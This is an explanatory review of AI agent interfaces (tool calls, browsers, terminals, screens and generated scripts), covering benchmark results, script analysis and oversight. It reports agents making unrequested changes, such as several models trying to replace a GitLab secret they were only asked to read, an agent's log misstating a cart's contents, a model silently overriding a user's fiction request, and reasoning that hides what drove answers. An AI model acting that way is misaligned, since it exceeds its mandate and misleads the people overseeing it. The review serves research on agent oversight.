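The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | Tools | Browser | Terminal |
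|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Three of the four models succeeded about equally often with the browser and the terminal. The browser cost two to eight times as much because the model had to process long accessibility trees and screenshots. Two smaller open-weight models did much better with the terminal. Gemma-4-31B's success rate was 46.1% with the terminal and 25.0% with the browser, while Qwen-3.6-27B's was 54.5% with the terminal and 34.8% with the browser. Weaker models seem to have particular trouble with web pages.

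The browser agent could read accessibility trees and run JavaScript inside a page, as well as use screenshots and clicks, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that saw only screenshots would have done. The researchers ran most configurations once, although results varied little for the two they repeated. The tasks were fairly simple, and most needed only a few API requests. The researchers adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from tests for web agents, so the tasks weren't obviously biased towards the terminal.

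#### Missing tools

The tool agents failed mostly because no suitable tool existed for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. One agent had to order an iPad. It found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task.

When Bechard and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 444 tasks that all three interfaces could in principle handle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 51.6% with tools, 69.6% with the browser and 72.7% with the terminal. The remaining gap came largely from tools that covered only part of an operation. For example, a tool for creating an incident report might accept only a few of the dozens of fields that the underlying API accepted.

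The most useful experiment for judging *NaSh* replaced the whole set of tools with a single one:

```
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

The tool sends any request to the platform's API and returns the response. The agent had no shell or files and couldn't write a loop, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed 73.5% of the full set of tasks at $0.15 each, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% at $0.25. Direct calls through one flexible tool were therefore as successful as the terminal, and cheaper. The terminal agents' behaviour fits this result, since 97.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tool calls in the ServiceNow runs that the researchers examined ran `curl`, a program that sends web requests. The study is therefore good evidence for broad access to APIs, but little evidence that scripts are better than direct calls.

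A terminal has advantages that these short tasks hardly used. An agent can use one to loop over hundreds of records, keep large results in a file instead of the prompt, and save notes for later tasks. When Bechard and colleagues let agents save notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its cost per task fell from $0.56 to $0.38.

#### Uneven success and unrequested changes

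Average success rates can hide how unreliable an agent is at a particular job. The ServiceNow tasks consist of 33 types with ten variants each. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed almost four fifths of the tasks but completed all ten variants of only 40.6% of the types, compared with 48.4% for the browser agent. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent was more reliable, completing all ten variants of 45.5% of the types, compared with 15.2% for the browser agent.

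The success checks tested only for the requested change, so Bechard and colleagues searched the logs for unrequested ones. On tasks that asked only for information, the terminal agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs. One task was to read the secret code for a GitLab news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the code. The researchers couldn't check the browser runs this way because, in those logs, a click that submits a form looks just like a click that opens a menu.

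### Comparisons on desktops and phones

Wei and colleagues compared graphical input with the command line on 343 OpenComputer tasks in 14 desktop applications, after removing applications whose tasks were unsuitable for a terminal.

| Interface | Model | Success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Screen | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Command line | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

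With the same model, the command line was more than four times as fast. The 5.8-point difference in success rate is less certain. It amounts to about 20 tasks and has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent samples.

The two agents also ran in different harnesses. The screen agent used OpenComputer's own loop, while the command-line agent used Claude Code with an added package of skills called CLI-Anything. Wei and colleagues suggest that seeing the screen helps even with tasks that a command line can do. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the screen from the effect of the harness. The speed of a screen agent also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 took less than half as long as Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the same interface, partly because it often combined several operations in one step.

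In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Android phones, to which developers can send shell commands through a program called the Android Debug Bridge. In one task, the agent had to delete a video from the Movies folder. Using the screen, the agent needed seven steps, including opening the Files app, searching for the video and confirming the deletion. The command-line agent listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again.

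The researchers tested agents on two existing sets of tasks, AndroidWorld and the harder MobileWorld. The best command-line agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks. The best screen agent they ran, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3% and 43.2%.

No model appears on both sides of the comparison, although Gu and colleagues describe the interface as the only thing that varied. The command-line agents mostly used leading commercial models, while the screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Command-line agents with the same four helper tools scored from 55.2% to 71.8% on AndroidWorld, depending on the model and harness. That range is much wider than the 2.5-point gap between the best command-line agent and the best screen agent. The study shows that a general coding agent can operate a phone without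 seeing the screen, but not which interface is better for a given model.

The command line had a much bigger lead on 45 new kinds of task, where command-line agents scored 60.7% to 68.9% and screen agents scored 22.2% to 33.3%. But Gu and colleagues picked these tasks because they are awkward to do on a touchscreen, such as deleting every installer file in the Downloads folder or listing the apps with permission to use the phone's location. They also made sure that each task had a command-line solution. The scores therefore show how the agents compare on tasks like these, but not on phone use in general.

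### What the screen shows and what commands combine

Agents using a terminal did as well as agents using a browser on business software, may have done slightly worse on desktop tasks, and did much better on phone tasks chosen to suit the terminal. The choice of tasks probably explains a good part of this variation.

Some tasks depend on things that exist only on the screen. Gu and colleagues found no command-line solution for 13 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, including copying details from a photograph of a receipt and drawing freehand. In ServiceNow, an administrator can temporarily act as another user. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on data that the browser stores. It failed every task that required this feature, whereas the browser agent needed two clicks and succeeded 95% of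 the time. *NaSh* rejects clicking because it is hard to explain and repeat, but a system that allowed only code would have to give up tasks like these.

Web pages can also save work by displaying results the platform has already calculated. For instance, GitLab ranks a project's contributors by their number of changes, so the browser agent could read a ranking that the terminal agent had to reconstruct. But reading isn't always easy, and the browser agent completed only 36% of tasks about dashboard charts and the terminal agent only 39%.

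Programs do better than screen agents when the answer requires combining many items. A database query can add up a month's expenses by category in one step, while a screen agent has to scroll through the entries and keep a running total. On the new phone tasks, the command line led by an average of about 52 points for totals and rankings and 41 points for filters with several conditions. Its lead was only about 30 points for bulk operations such as deleting many files, because a screen agent can complete them by repeating the same taps. The number of taps still grows with the number of files, whereas a loop takes no longer to write for 500 files than for five.

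Agents also did better at creating records through the terminal. Averaged over the four models, they completed 89% of the form-filling tasks in ServiceNow, compared with 67% through the browser. In the terminal, they could send all the fields in a single request, without finding each box on the page. However, Bechard and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the terminal and the browser in 11 of the 18 categories of business task.

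### Agents that use both

If each interface is better at different tasks, an agent with both should beat an agent with one. Bechard and colleagues first estimated the possible gain. On ServiceNow with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the terminal agent failed. Choosing the right interface for each task would have given a success rate of 89.1%, more than 15 percentage points above either agent alone. Part of this gain is luck, since two runs of the same agent would also succeed on somewhat different tasks.

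They then gave one agent both interfaces and let the model choose. These are the results for all 729 tasks:

| Model | Terminal | Browser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.0%, $1.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 81.4%, $2.22 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the second interface and cost more than three times as much as with the terminal alone. It often chose poorly between the two. On ServiceNow, it used the browser for 82% of its calls, although its instructions favoured the terminal for work with data. Filtering a list through the page's menu could take it 30 to 50 calls, when a few API requests would have been enough. On some dashboard tasks it combined the two well, finding the right dashboard through the terminal and then opening it in the browser to read the chart. Claude Opus 4.6 did better overall, but its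 1.5-point lead over the browser is about one standard error.

Results on OSWorld-Verified are also mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% through the screen alone and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which can also run code. Pointer Agent is a different harness as well, so code access may not account for all of the gain. Being able to run code evidently doesn't guarantee a better result. Yutori also lists several harnesses that used Claude Opus 4.5. One without a code channel scored 67.1%, while those that had one and made a single attempt at each task scored between 66.0% and 76.3%.

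Switching back and forth between code and clicks may itself cause problems. In the analysis of OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 switched more than the other models, and 45% of its runs scored zero, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5, which worked mostly through code. The analysis covers only one run per model and task. MiniMax M3 is also a weaker model, so the switching could be a result of its difficulties rather than their cause.

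Bechard and colleagues recommend that agents use an API by default and open a browser only for the kinds of task that need one. This would avoid most of the browser's cost. They didn't test this rule, and let the model choose in every mixed run.

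## Generated scripts

A generated script is a program, written by a model, with three properties:

- It exists as text before it runs.
- Its text fixes the control flow, meaning which step follows which and under what condition.
- The computer can run it again without the model.

The loop that deletes every file in /logs ending in `.log` has all three. A series of direct calls doesn't, because the model chose each step after seeing the previous result, and the record is complete only when the run is over. Someone could replay a saved record, but it names only `app.log` and `error.log`. If a program had since created `access.log`, the loop would delete it but the replay wouldn't.

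### Three ways for a model to write code

Some agents write code as their next action. The model writes a few lines, the harness runs them, and the model reads the output before it writes more. Each piece of code sets the control flow for its own steps, but the model still decides which piece comes next. A piece may need variables that earlier pieces left in memory, so it won't always run by itself.

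Other systems have the model write the whole script before anything runs. *AutoDroid-V2* (2024) does this on phones, giving the model the task and a document about the app. In *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026), the model lists the steps towards a goal and then writes a fragment of code for each one. It plans from a screenshot and a text outline of the opening page, so it has to anticipate pages it hasn't seen.

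A script can also be made from earlier runs. In *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent completes a task by operating the screen, and a model then turns the successful run into a function for similar tasks. *UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches a coding agent's past runs for reusable functions, such as one that adds a keyboard shortcut to a code editor. The script doesn't exist until after the first run, so a person can read it only before later runs.

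| Practice | Text before it runs | Fixed control flow | Runs again without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as the next action | Yes, piece by piece | Only within each piece | Only if it doesn't rely on earlier pieces |
| Whole script in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Script from earlier runs | From the second run on | Yes | Yes |

Agents seem to do better when they explore before writing code. Chen and colleagues tested their system on 116 types of Android task with GPT-4.1. When the model wrote the code without an exploratory run, the success rate fell from 51.7% to 32.5%.

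Some agents save what worked in earlier runs as advice for later prompts. This advice isn't a script, because the model still has to work through the steps each time, as *Agentic Compilation* (2026) points out.

*NaSh* recommends generating a whole script that the user can keep. Much of the evidence in favour of code comes from agents that write it one action at a time, so this evidence only partly supports the recommendation.

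### CodeAct

Early systems had models write code to control robots and game characters. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general method, CodeAct, in which an agent writes every action on its environment as Python code. The model gets back the output or an error message, and can use the error to correct its code.

They compared Python with two other formats for actions. For a tool that looks up a price, the three might look like this:

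```
Python   get_price("laptop", "Germany")
JSON     {"tool": "get_price",
          "product": "laptop", "country": "Germany"}
text     get_price: laptop, Germany
```

Most tool calls use JSON, a structured notation. For a single call, the JSON, text and Python formats differ only in syntax. Python has an advantage when a task needs many calls. An agent writing Python can check ten countries with one loop and keep the lowest price in a variable, while an agent using the JSON or text format in this study had to write a separate action for each country.

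The researchers tested 17 models on each kind of task. With single calls, most models did about as well or better in Python. Open models were consistently weakest with JSON, but commercial models handled it well, perhaps because their developers had trained them on it.

The other test had 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with a limit of ten turns. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% in Python, 52.4% in JSON and 53.7% in text. It took an average of 5.5 turns in Python and more than 7.5 in the other formats. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but some of those 12 were open models that solved very few tasks. One solved two tasks in Python and none in the other formats. Python also gave the highest success rate for seven of the nine commercial models, most of which solved enough tasks for a meaningful comparison.

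### What later comparisons found

Models have changed a lot since then, and developers now train them extensively to make tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. On 309 tasks, each model either made JSON tool calls or wrote one Python program that called the same tools.

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with programs as with tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra improved most, by 10.6 points each, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% both ways. But the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with programs, at 77.0% compared with 78.6%, because of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a line break, and their scores fell by 20 to 27 points. Without these three, the averages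 are 82.3% for programs and 78.0% for tool calls.

Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models handle programs better, but GPT-5.4-mini failed where the earlier and smaller GPT-5-nano succeeded. The test also put programs at a disadvantage because it ended as soon as the code had run. An agent in normal use would have received the syntax error and could have tried again.

The tools in this experiment only returned the arguments they received, which matters most for the results on chains of dependent calls. For chains of at least 12 calls, programs led by 18.8 points. In one short example, the model had to get a circle's circumference from one tool and pass it to another as the side of a square. The tool couldn't supply a circumference, so the program calculated it as 2 × π × 7. The experiment shows that models can write long series of correct calls in a program, but not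 that they can handle what real tools return.

For programming work, the format seems to matter less. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with a shell and read-only file tools, and with a single tool that runs code. For a given agent and type of task, success rates differed by less than three percentage points across the three setups. This agrees with what Xu and colleagues found when they gave agents Python blocks instead of a shell.

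Costs varied more. The table compares the code-only agent with the cheaper of the other two set-ups.

| Task | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 24.6% cheaper | 6.7% cheaper |
| Repairing software | 14.4% dearer | 19.9% cheaper |

The 6.7% and 14.4% figures could be due to chance. Codex saved money on repairs by putting about two and a half operations into each step instead of one. Claude Code's extra cost came mostly from bugs that it failed to fix in at least some attempts.

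### Programs that call tools

An agent with a shell can combine commands, but it normally calls tools from an MCP server one at a time. In September 2025, Varda and Pai at the internet company Cloudflare described a way around this limit in *Code Mode*. Their software converts the server's tool definitions into functions in TypeScript, a programming language. The model receives a single tool for running code and writes a program that calls those functions.

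The program runs in a sandbox without internet access. When it calls a function, the request goes to the harness, which passes it to the right MCP server and returns the result to the program. The model receives only what the program prints.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* followed in November 2025 with an example that shows why this saves tokens. A user asks the agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's record in Salesforce. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript as the result of one call and then writes it out again, token by token, as an argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. A program can move the text without the model reading it:

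```
transcript = get_document("meeting-notes")
update_record("lead-42", notes=transcript)
```

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a larger case, in which a manager wants to know who has exceeded their travel budget. The program fetches the expenses of 20 employees, adds up each employee's expenses, compares each total with that person's limit and prints the names of the two or three who exceeded it. The program processes more than 2,000 expense items, none of which enters the prompt.

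On Anthropic's platform, the program pauses at each tool call while the developer's application carries it out, then continues with the result. The application handles as many tool calls as before, but the model doesn't have to run between them. Anthropic counts at least 19 model runs saved when a program makes 20 calls, assuming the model would otherwise have made them one by one. Models can also send many independent calls in a single reply, which saves most of the same round trips, but all the results still end up in the prompt.

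Sending many direct calls at once has limits too. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 reliably sent up to 70 calls in one reply, began to omit some at 72 and failed every time at 100. When it wrote a program instead, the program made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 calls with either method, so the limit doesn't apply to every model. Programs used fewer tokens than direct calls for about 26 or more calls. With fewer calls, the longer instructions for writing programs outweighed the saving.

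#### How much programs save

The most striking savings come from leaving out tool definitions. Anthropic estimates that token use in the Google Drive example falls from 150,000 to 2,000 because the model looks up only the definitions it needs. In *Code Mode*, a second Cloudflare article, Carey describes a server that covers the company's whole API of more than 2,500 operations with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens, while defining a separate tool for every operation would take 1.17 million.

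An agent that makes direct calls can achieve these savings too, by looking up tools on demand. Anthropic reports that this cut one prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The single `api_call` tool that Bechard and colleagues tested also avoided long lists of definitions. But keeping intermediate results away from the model requires a program to process them instead.

Measured savings on whole tasks are smaller. Anthropic's average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a project-management test with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, programs cost about 8% more and scored the same.

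*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary MCP calls with model-written programs on ten servers. The agent using direct calls often took dozens of turns, while the agent writing programs finished most tasks with one program. In most cases, three GPT-4o judges rated the quality of the two agents' work about equally. Programs did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, typically because the model hadn't written a branch for a situation it didn't foresee. With direct calls, the model could see the problem and change its approach.

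A program has to specify such things in advance, including when a loop should stop. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore recommends programs for stages with predictable control flow, and direct calls where each result needs fresh judgement. It also recommends direct calls for actions that change data or need approval. *NaSh* takes nearly the opposite position and favours scripts for operations that a user might need to undo. They differ partly because OpenAI wants a clear point at which to ask for permission, while *NaSh* would let the script run and keep the old versions of any files it changed.

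These programs are text with fixed control flow, but most run only once. Cloudflare creates a new sandbox for each program and then discards the sandbox. To rerun a script, somebody has to save its text and keep access to the same tools. Anthropic suggests that agents save working code as functions for later use.

### Composition code and adapter tasks

Someone who can read a script may still be unable to work out everything it will do. Gyawali and colleagues therefore separate a script's commands and tests, which they call adapter tasks, from the composition code, which connects these tasks and passes data between them.

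Their example deletes every file in a directory except those open in Vim, a text editor. Vim normally marks an open file by creating a hidden companion, so that `notes.txt` has `.notes.txt.swp` next to it. In simplified form, the script is:

```
for f in *; do
  if [ -f "$f" ] && [ ! -f ".$f.swp" ]; then
    rm "$f"
  fi
done
```

The adapter tasks are the two tests in square brackets and the `rm` command. The composition code is the loop, the `if` and the `&&`, which requires both tests to succeed.

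Software can analyse the composition code completely. It can establish that `rm` runs only when the name belongs to a file that has no Vim swap file beside it. It can't establish that the file is closed, because a Vim user can turn swap files off or store them elsewhere. It also can't determine from this code alone that `rm` would treat a file named `-v` as an option and fail to delete it. Both facts depend on how Vim and `rm` behave, and the script doesn't contain the code for either program.

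The amount of composition code depends on how the model writes the script. The log-file task can be a loop with a test and an `rm`, or it can be one command:

```
find /logs -type f -name '*.log' -delete
```

Here `find` handles the search, the conditions and the deletion. The command is shorter and readable to someone who knows `find`, but it has no composition code to analyse.

*NaSh* would counter this by generating code in two phases. The model would first split the user's request into a description of the workflow and a description of each task. It would then write composition code for the workflow and adapter code for the tasks. Gyawali and colleagues want to use libraries of annotations that record each command's options, inputs and outputs. If a command has no annotation, *NaSh* would use random test inputs instead.

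The division also applies to programs that call tools. In the travel-budget program, the loop over employees is composition code and `get_expenses` is an adapter task. OpenAI lets developers declare the format of a tool's result. This declaration works as a partial annotation because it describes what the function returns but not what it changes.

### Hard cases

#### Mouse coordinates

A model can write a script that works the mouse:

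```
pyautogui.click(412, 310)
pyautogui.press("delete")
```

A script that deletes a file by clicking at fixed screen coordinates is text, runs its steps in order without branching, and doesn't need the model to run. But a reader can't tell from the script what it deletes. If the window has moved or a new file has pushed the others down, the same click selects something else. The script repeats the same actions every time, but it has the same effect only if the screen starts out the same.

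Chen and colleagues translate each recorded click into code that finds its target by description. To fill in a password, for instance, the script looks for an editable field labelled "password" and stops with an error if there isn't one. Without this translation, the success rate on Android tasks fell from 51.7% to 40.2%. Such a script is much easier to inspect, but it depends on the application to label its controls.

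Some developers keep clicks out of programs. Anthropic's platform doesn't let programs call its tools for operating a screen or browser, so the model has to call them directly. The reusable functions in *UltraCUA* exclude clicks that require finding a target on the screen.

#### A language model inside the script

A script can hand a decision back to a model:

```
for f in files:
    if ask_model("Is this a log file?", f) == "yes":
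        delete(f)
```

This version could recognise `app.log.1` as a log file, which the rule about names ending in `.log` can't do. But a reader can no longer tell from the script which files it will delete, because it deletes whatever the model accepts. The model's answer may also change from one run to the next.

*AutoRPA* allows such calls for information that ordinary code can't extract from a page, and also consults a model when several controls fit a description. Even the version that Chen and colleagues label "code only" used about 2,700 tokens per Android task with GPT-4.1. A script like this can't run without a model, so it lacks one of the three defining properties. This matters less when the model only picks between two similar buttons, which leaves most of the script predictable, than when it decides what to delete and so controls the result. Saving the model's answers would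 allow an exact replay on the same files, but wouldn't determine what the script does with new ones.

#### Code from somewhere else

This line downloads a program and runs it immediately:

```
curl -s "$CLEANUP_URL" | sh
```

The user can read the line, but the code it runs is on someone else's server. The server's owner can change that code at any time, so the same line may do something different tomorrow. A script that installs the latest version of a software package has the same weakness. The usual remedy is to download the code first, read it, and have the script run that saved copy.

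Some systems limit the problem by restricting what a program can reach. OpenAI's programs can't install packages, use the network directly or start other programs. They can still call a shell tool if the developer has allowed it, and the shell may have fewer restrictions. *NaSh* blocks the network unless the user grants access, but the user can't allow only some of a command's network use. A user who lets a command download a table of data also lets it download code.

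## Explainability: what a call log, a screen recording and a script reveal

Gyawali and colleagues reject system calls and clicks partly for their "lack of explainability", a term they leave undefined. A user who wants an agent's work on the /logs folder explained could be asking any of three questions:

- What did the agent do? For example, which files did it delete?
- What would it do in other circumstances, such as next month, when the folder holds different files?
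- Why did the model choose these actions?

The three kinds of record answer different questions.

| Record | What did it do? | What would it do elsewhere? | Why did the model choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call log | Lists the requests and the replies | No answer | No answer |
| Screen recording | Shows what appeared on the screen | No answer | No answer |
| Script | Gives the steps, but often not the files affected | Gives the rule, except for what outside programs do | No answer |

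A script by itself is a poor record of a particular run, because a line such as `rm /logs/*.log` doesn't show which files it deleted. To identify them afterwards, the user needs a summary of the run's effects or a listing of the folder from before the run.

### What the agent did

A call log reliably records what the model requested, because the harness writes down each call as it carries it out. It is less reliable about the effects, especially when the log shown to users includes descriptions written by the model. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a text trace with screenshots. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log's statement that the cart held three items, but it held only two.

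A look at the cart would have exposed that error, but other errors are hard to see on a screen. Wei and colleagues had people decide whether each of 120 completed runs from their OpenComputer test had succeeded, then compared two automatic judges with the human verdicts. One was a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. The other was an ordinary program that read the application's state, such as saved files and settings databases. Both used the same checklists.

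| Judge | Agreed with people on whole tasks | Agreed on checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Model with traces and screenshots | 95 of 120 | 92.2% |
| Program reading application state | 113 of 120 | 97.3% |

Wei and colleagues explain that important mistakes in a crowded window can be tiny. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. A terminal window shows only its latest output, so evidence of a mistake may have scrolled out of sight.

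The human judges worked from the same recorded runs, so the model probably misread the available evidence in some of its 25 disagreements. The programs agreed with people only about 85% of the time until Wei and colleagues used trial runs to find and fix faults in the code. The researchers also left 17 tasks out of OpenComputer because no program could check them fully. For instance, it is hard to tell from a diagram's file whether an arrow appears to join the right two boxes.

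Even so, the best evidence of what an agent did was usually the state of the computer afterwards. This supports the effect summaries that *NaSh* proposes, but it doesn't favour scripts, because a harness could produce the same kind of summary for an agent that clicks or makes direct calls.

### What it would do with a different folder

Here are two short scripts for deleting log files:

```
rm /logs/*.log
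find /logs -name '*.log' -delete
```

Suppose a careful user first tries each one on a copy of a folder that contains only `a.log`, `b.log` and `notes.txt`. Both delete the two logs and leave the notes. The effect summaries match, and so would recordings of the folder. On a fuller folder, the results differ:

| Entry in /logs | `rm` version | `find` version |
|---|---|---|
| `app.log` | Deleted | Deleted |
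| `.system.log` | Kept | Deleted |
| `archive/march.log` | Kept | Deleted |
| An empty directory named `old.log` | Kept, with an error message | Deleted |

By default, the shell's `*` skips hidden files and the contents of subdirectories, while `find` includes both. This `find` command also matches directories because it lacks `-type f`, which limits the search to ordinary files.

Someone who knows both commands can spot these differences without running anything, and can then add a hidden file and a subdirectory to the test folder. A log of direct calls contains no such rule, so what the agent will do with `.system.log` isn't determined until the model generates its calls in that run. The user can test the agent on a folder with a hidden file, but the agent may handle the file differently on the next run.

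Understanding a script requires knowledge that isn't in the script. Neither line refers to hidden files, but Bash's `dotglob` setting makes `*` include them, so the same text can delete different files on two computers.

The Vim script in *NaSh*, which is meant to spare open files by looking for swap files beside them, has a more serious gap. Many people configure Vim to keep all its swap files in one place, with a line such as `set directory=~/.vim/swap//`. For them, the script goes wrong like this:

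1. The user opens `notes.txt`, and Vim creates the swap file in `~/.vim/swap`.
2. The script reaches `notes.txt` and looks for `.notes.txt.swp` in the same folder.
3. It finds nothing, so it runs `rm` on a file that the user is editing.

Vim still has the text in memory, so the user can save it again, but anyone who closes the editor without noticing loses the file. The script can also wrongly skip a file that nobody has open, because Vim can leave a swap file behind after a crash.

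The script's code and comments accurately describe its test, but they don't state the mistaken assumption behind it, that a file with no swap file beside it must be closed. A reader who knows Vim well may notice the assumption, but nothing in the text warns other readers about it.

### Analysing a script without running it

Software can do some of the reading through static analysis, which examines a program without executing it. A common form is symbolic execution, the technique that NaSh would use to generate test folders. The tool replaces actual values with symbols and follows each branch they could lead to. Horváth, Kovács and Porkoláb (2024) point out in *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* that checking every path is intractable because there are so many. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row give over a million paths.

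Shell scripts are particularly difficult to analyse, because other programs do most of the work and the shell fills in file names and variables only as it runs. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, present a tool for them called SaSh. Kallas, one of the authors of *NaSh*, worked on it too. Their main example is an updater for Steam, a video game store, which in 2015 deleted users' files. These are the two lines responsible, which are more than 300 lines apart in the original:

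```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is supposed to store the location of the updater's own folder, and the second empties that folder. SaSh finds the fault as follows:

1. It treats the path used to start the script, which the shell calls `$0`, as unknown.
2. The command `cd`, which changes folder, can succeed or fail, so SaSh considers both cases.
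3. If `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` holds the name of the folder. If it fails, `echo` never runs and `STEAMROOT` is empty.
4. In the second case, the last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete.
5. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold, confirms that this case is possible, and SaSh prints a warning.

The failure happens if someone starts the updater from inside its own folder by typing only its name. SaSh found it in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds. SaSh's warning disappears after the script is repaired to run `rm` only if `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. ShellCheck, a popular tool that searches scripts for suspicious patterns, gives the same warning before and after the repair.

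Such faults are easy for a person to miss. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows two attempted repairs of the Steam script that differ by one character. Changing `!=` to `=` in the test turns a script that can never delete from the top of the file system into one that can delete only from there.

In a test on 61 faulty scripts with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115 and gave no false alarms on the repaired versions, while ShellCheck flagged 42. This result probably overstates how well SaSh works, because its developers drew up its list of faults after reviewing the same scripts. SaSh's discovery of 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects is better evidence. The projects' maintainers had accepted 27 of the proposed repairs when the paper appeared.

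#### Where outside commands limit the analysis

SaSh relies on handwritten descriptions of what each command requires and changes, because it can't look inside programs such as `rm`. The description of `rm -r` specifies which paths the command accepts and that those paths no longer exist if it succeeds. SaSh treats a command without a description as having no effects, so a script could call a company's own clean-up program and delete a whole archive without triggering a warning.

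SaSh also treats each command it knows as succeeding or failing as a whole, although `rm a b c` can delete two files and fail on the third. It normally follows a loop for only three iterations. These shortcuts make the analysis practical, but they mean a script with no warnings may still be dangerous.

SaSh probably wouldn't warn about either of the problems described earlier. Its model of the file system records whether a path is a file, a directory or deleted, and whether anything has read the file, but not whether an editor has it open. The model also represents the names that match a wildcard as an unknown value, so SaSh can't report that `*.log` skips hidden files.

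To describe more commands, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues propose that a language model read each command's manual and work out the valid ways to use it. Software would then run the command in test folders and record what changed. This would help with unfamiliar clean-up programs, but it wouldn't show what the user wants, which was the difficulty with the one bug SaSh missed. A Debian installation script printed a list of packages and then deleted the folder the user had named. Scripts often delete a folder on request, so only someone who knew the purpose of the command could recognise this as a mistake.

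### Why the model chose it

Suppose the user asks why `app.log.1` is still there. If the agent wrote a script, the code gives part of the answer, because it selects only files whose names end in `.log`. But the code doesn't explain why the model chose that rule. The rule may have left out renamed logs by mistake, or on the assumption that the user would want to keep them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text isn't always available. In the OpenComputer runs, for example, GPT-5.4 returned only its actions. When a model does give reasons, they may not explain its action. Researchers call them faithful if they reflect what determined the model's choice.

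*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one way to check whether a step in a model's reasoning caused its answer. If someone replaces the step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step wasn't a cause. In another common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

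Reasoning can also leave out a decision without giving a false reason for it. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history in which the American president Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model overrode the request and wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson, which nobody could have predicted from its reasoning.

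*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. A model can often answer a question with a planted hint without working anything out, so the hint tests may exaggerate how unfaithful reasoning is in long agent tasks. If an agent has to compare dozens of files in writing before it can choose which to delete, its notes probably affect the choice. The notes can help someone look for a fault, but they don't prove what caused it.

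Once a script exists, the model's reasons for writing it matter less because they can't affect later runs. A user can judge the rule in the script without knowing why the model chose it. With direct calls, a mistaken reason can change any later step.

### How well people check the records

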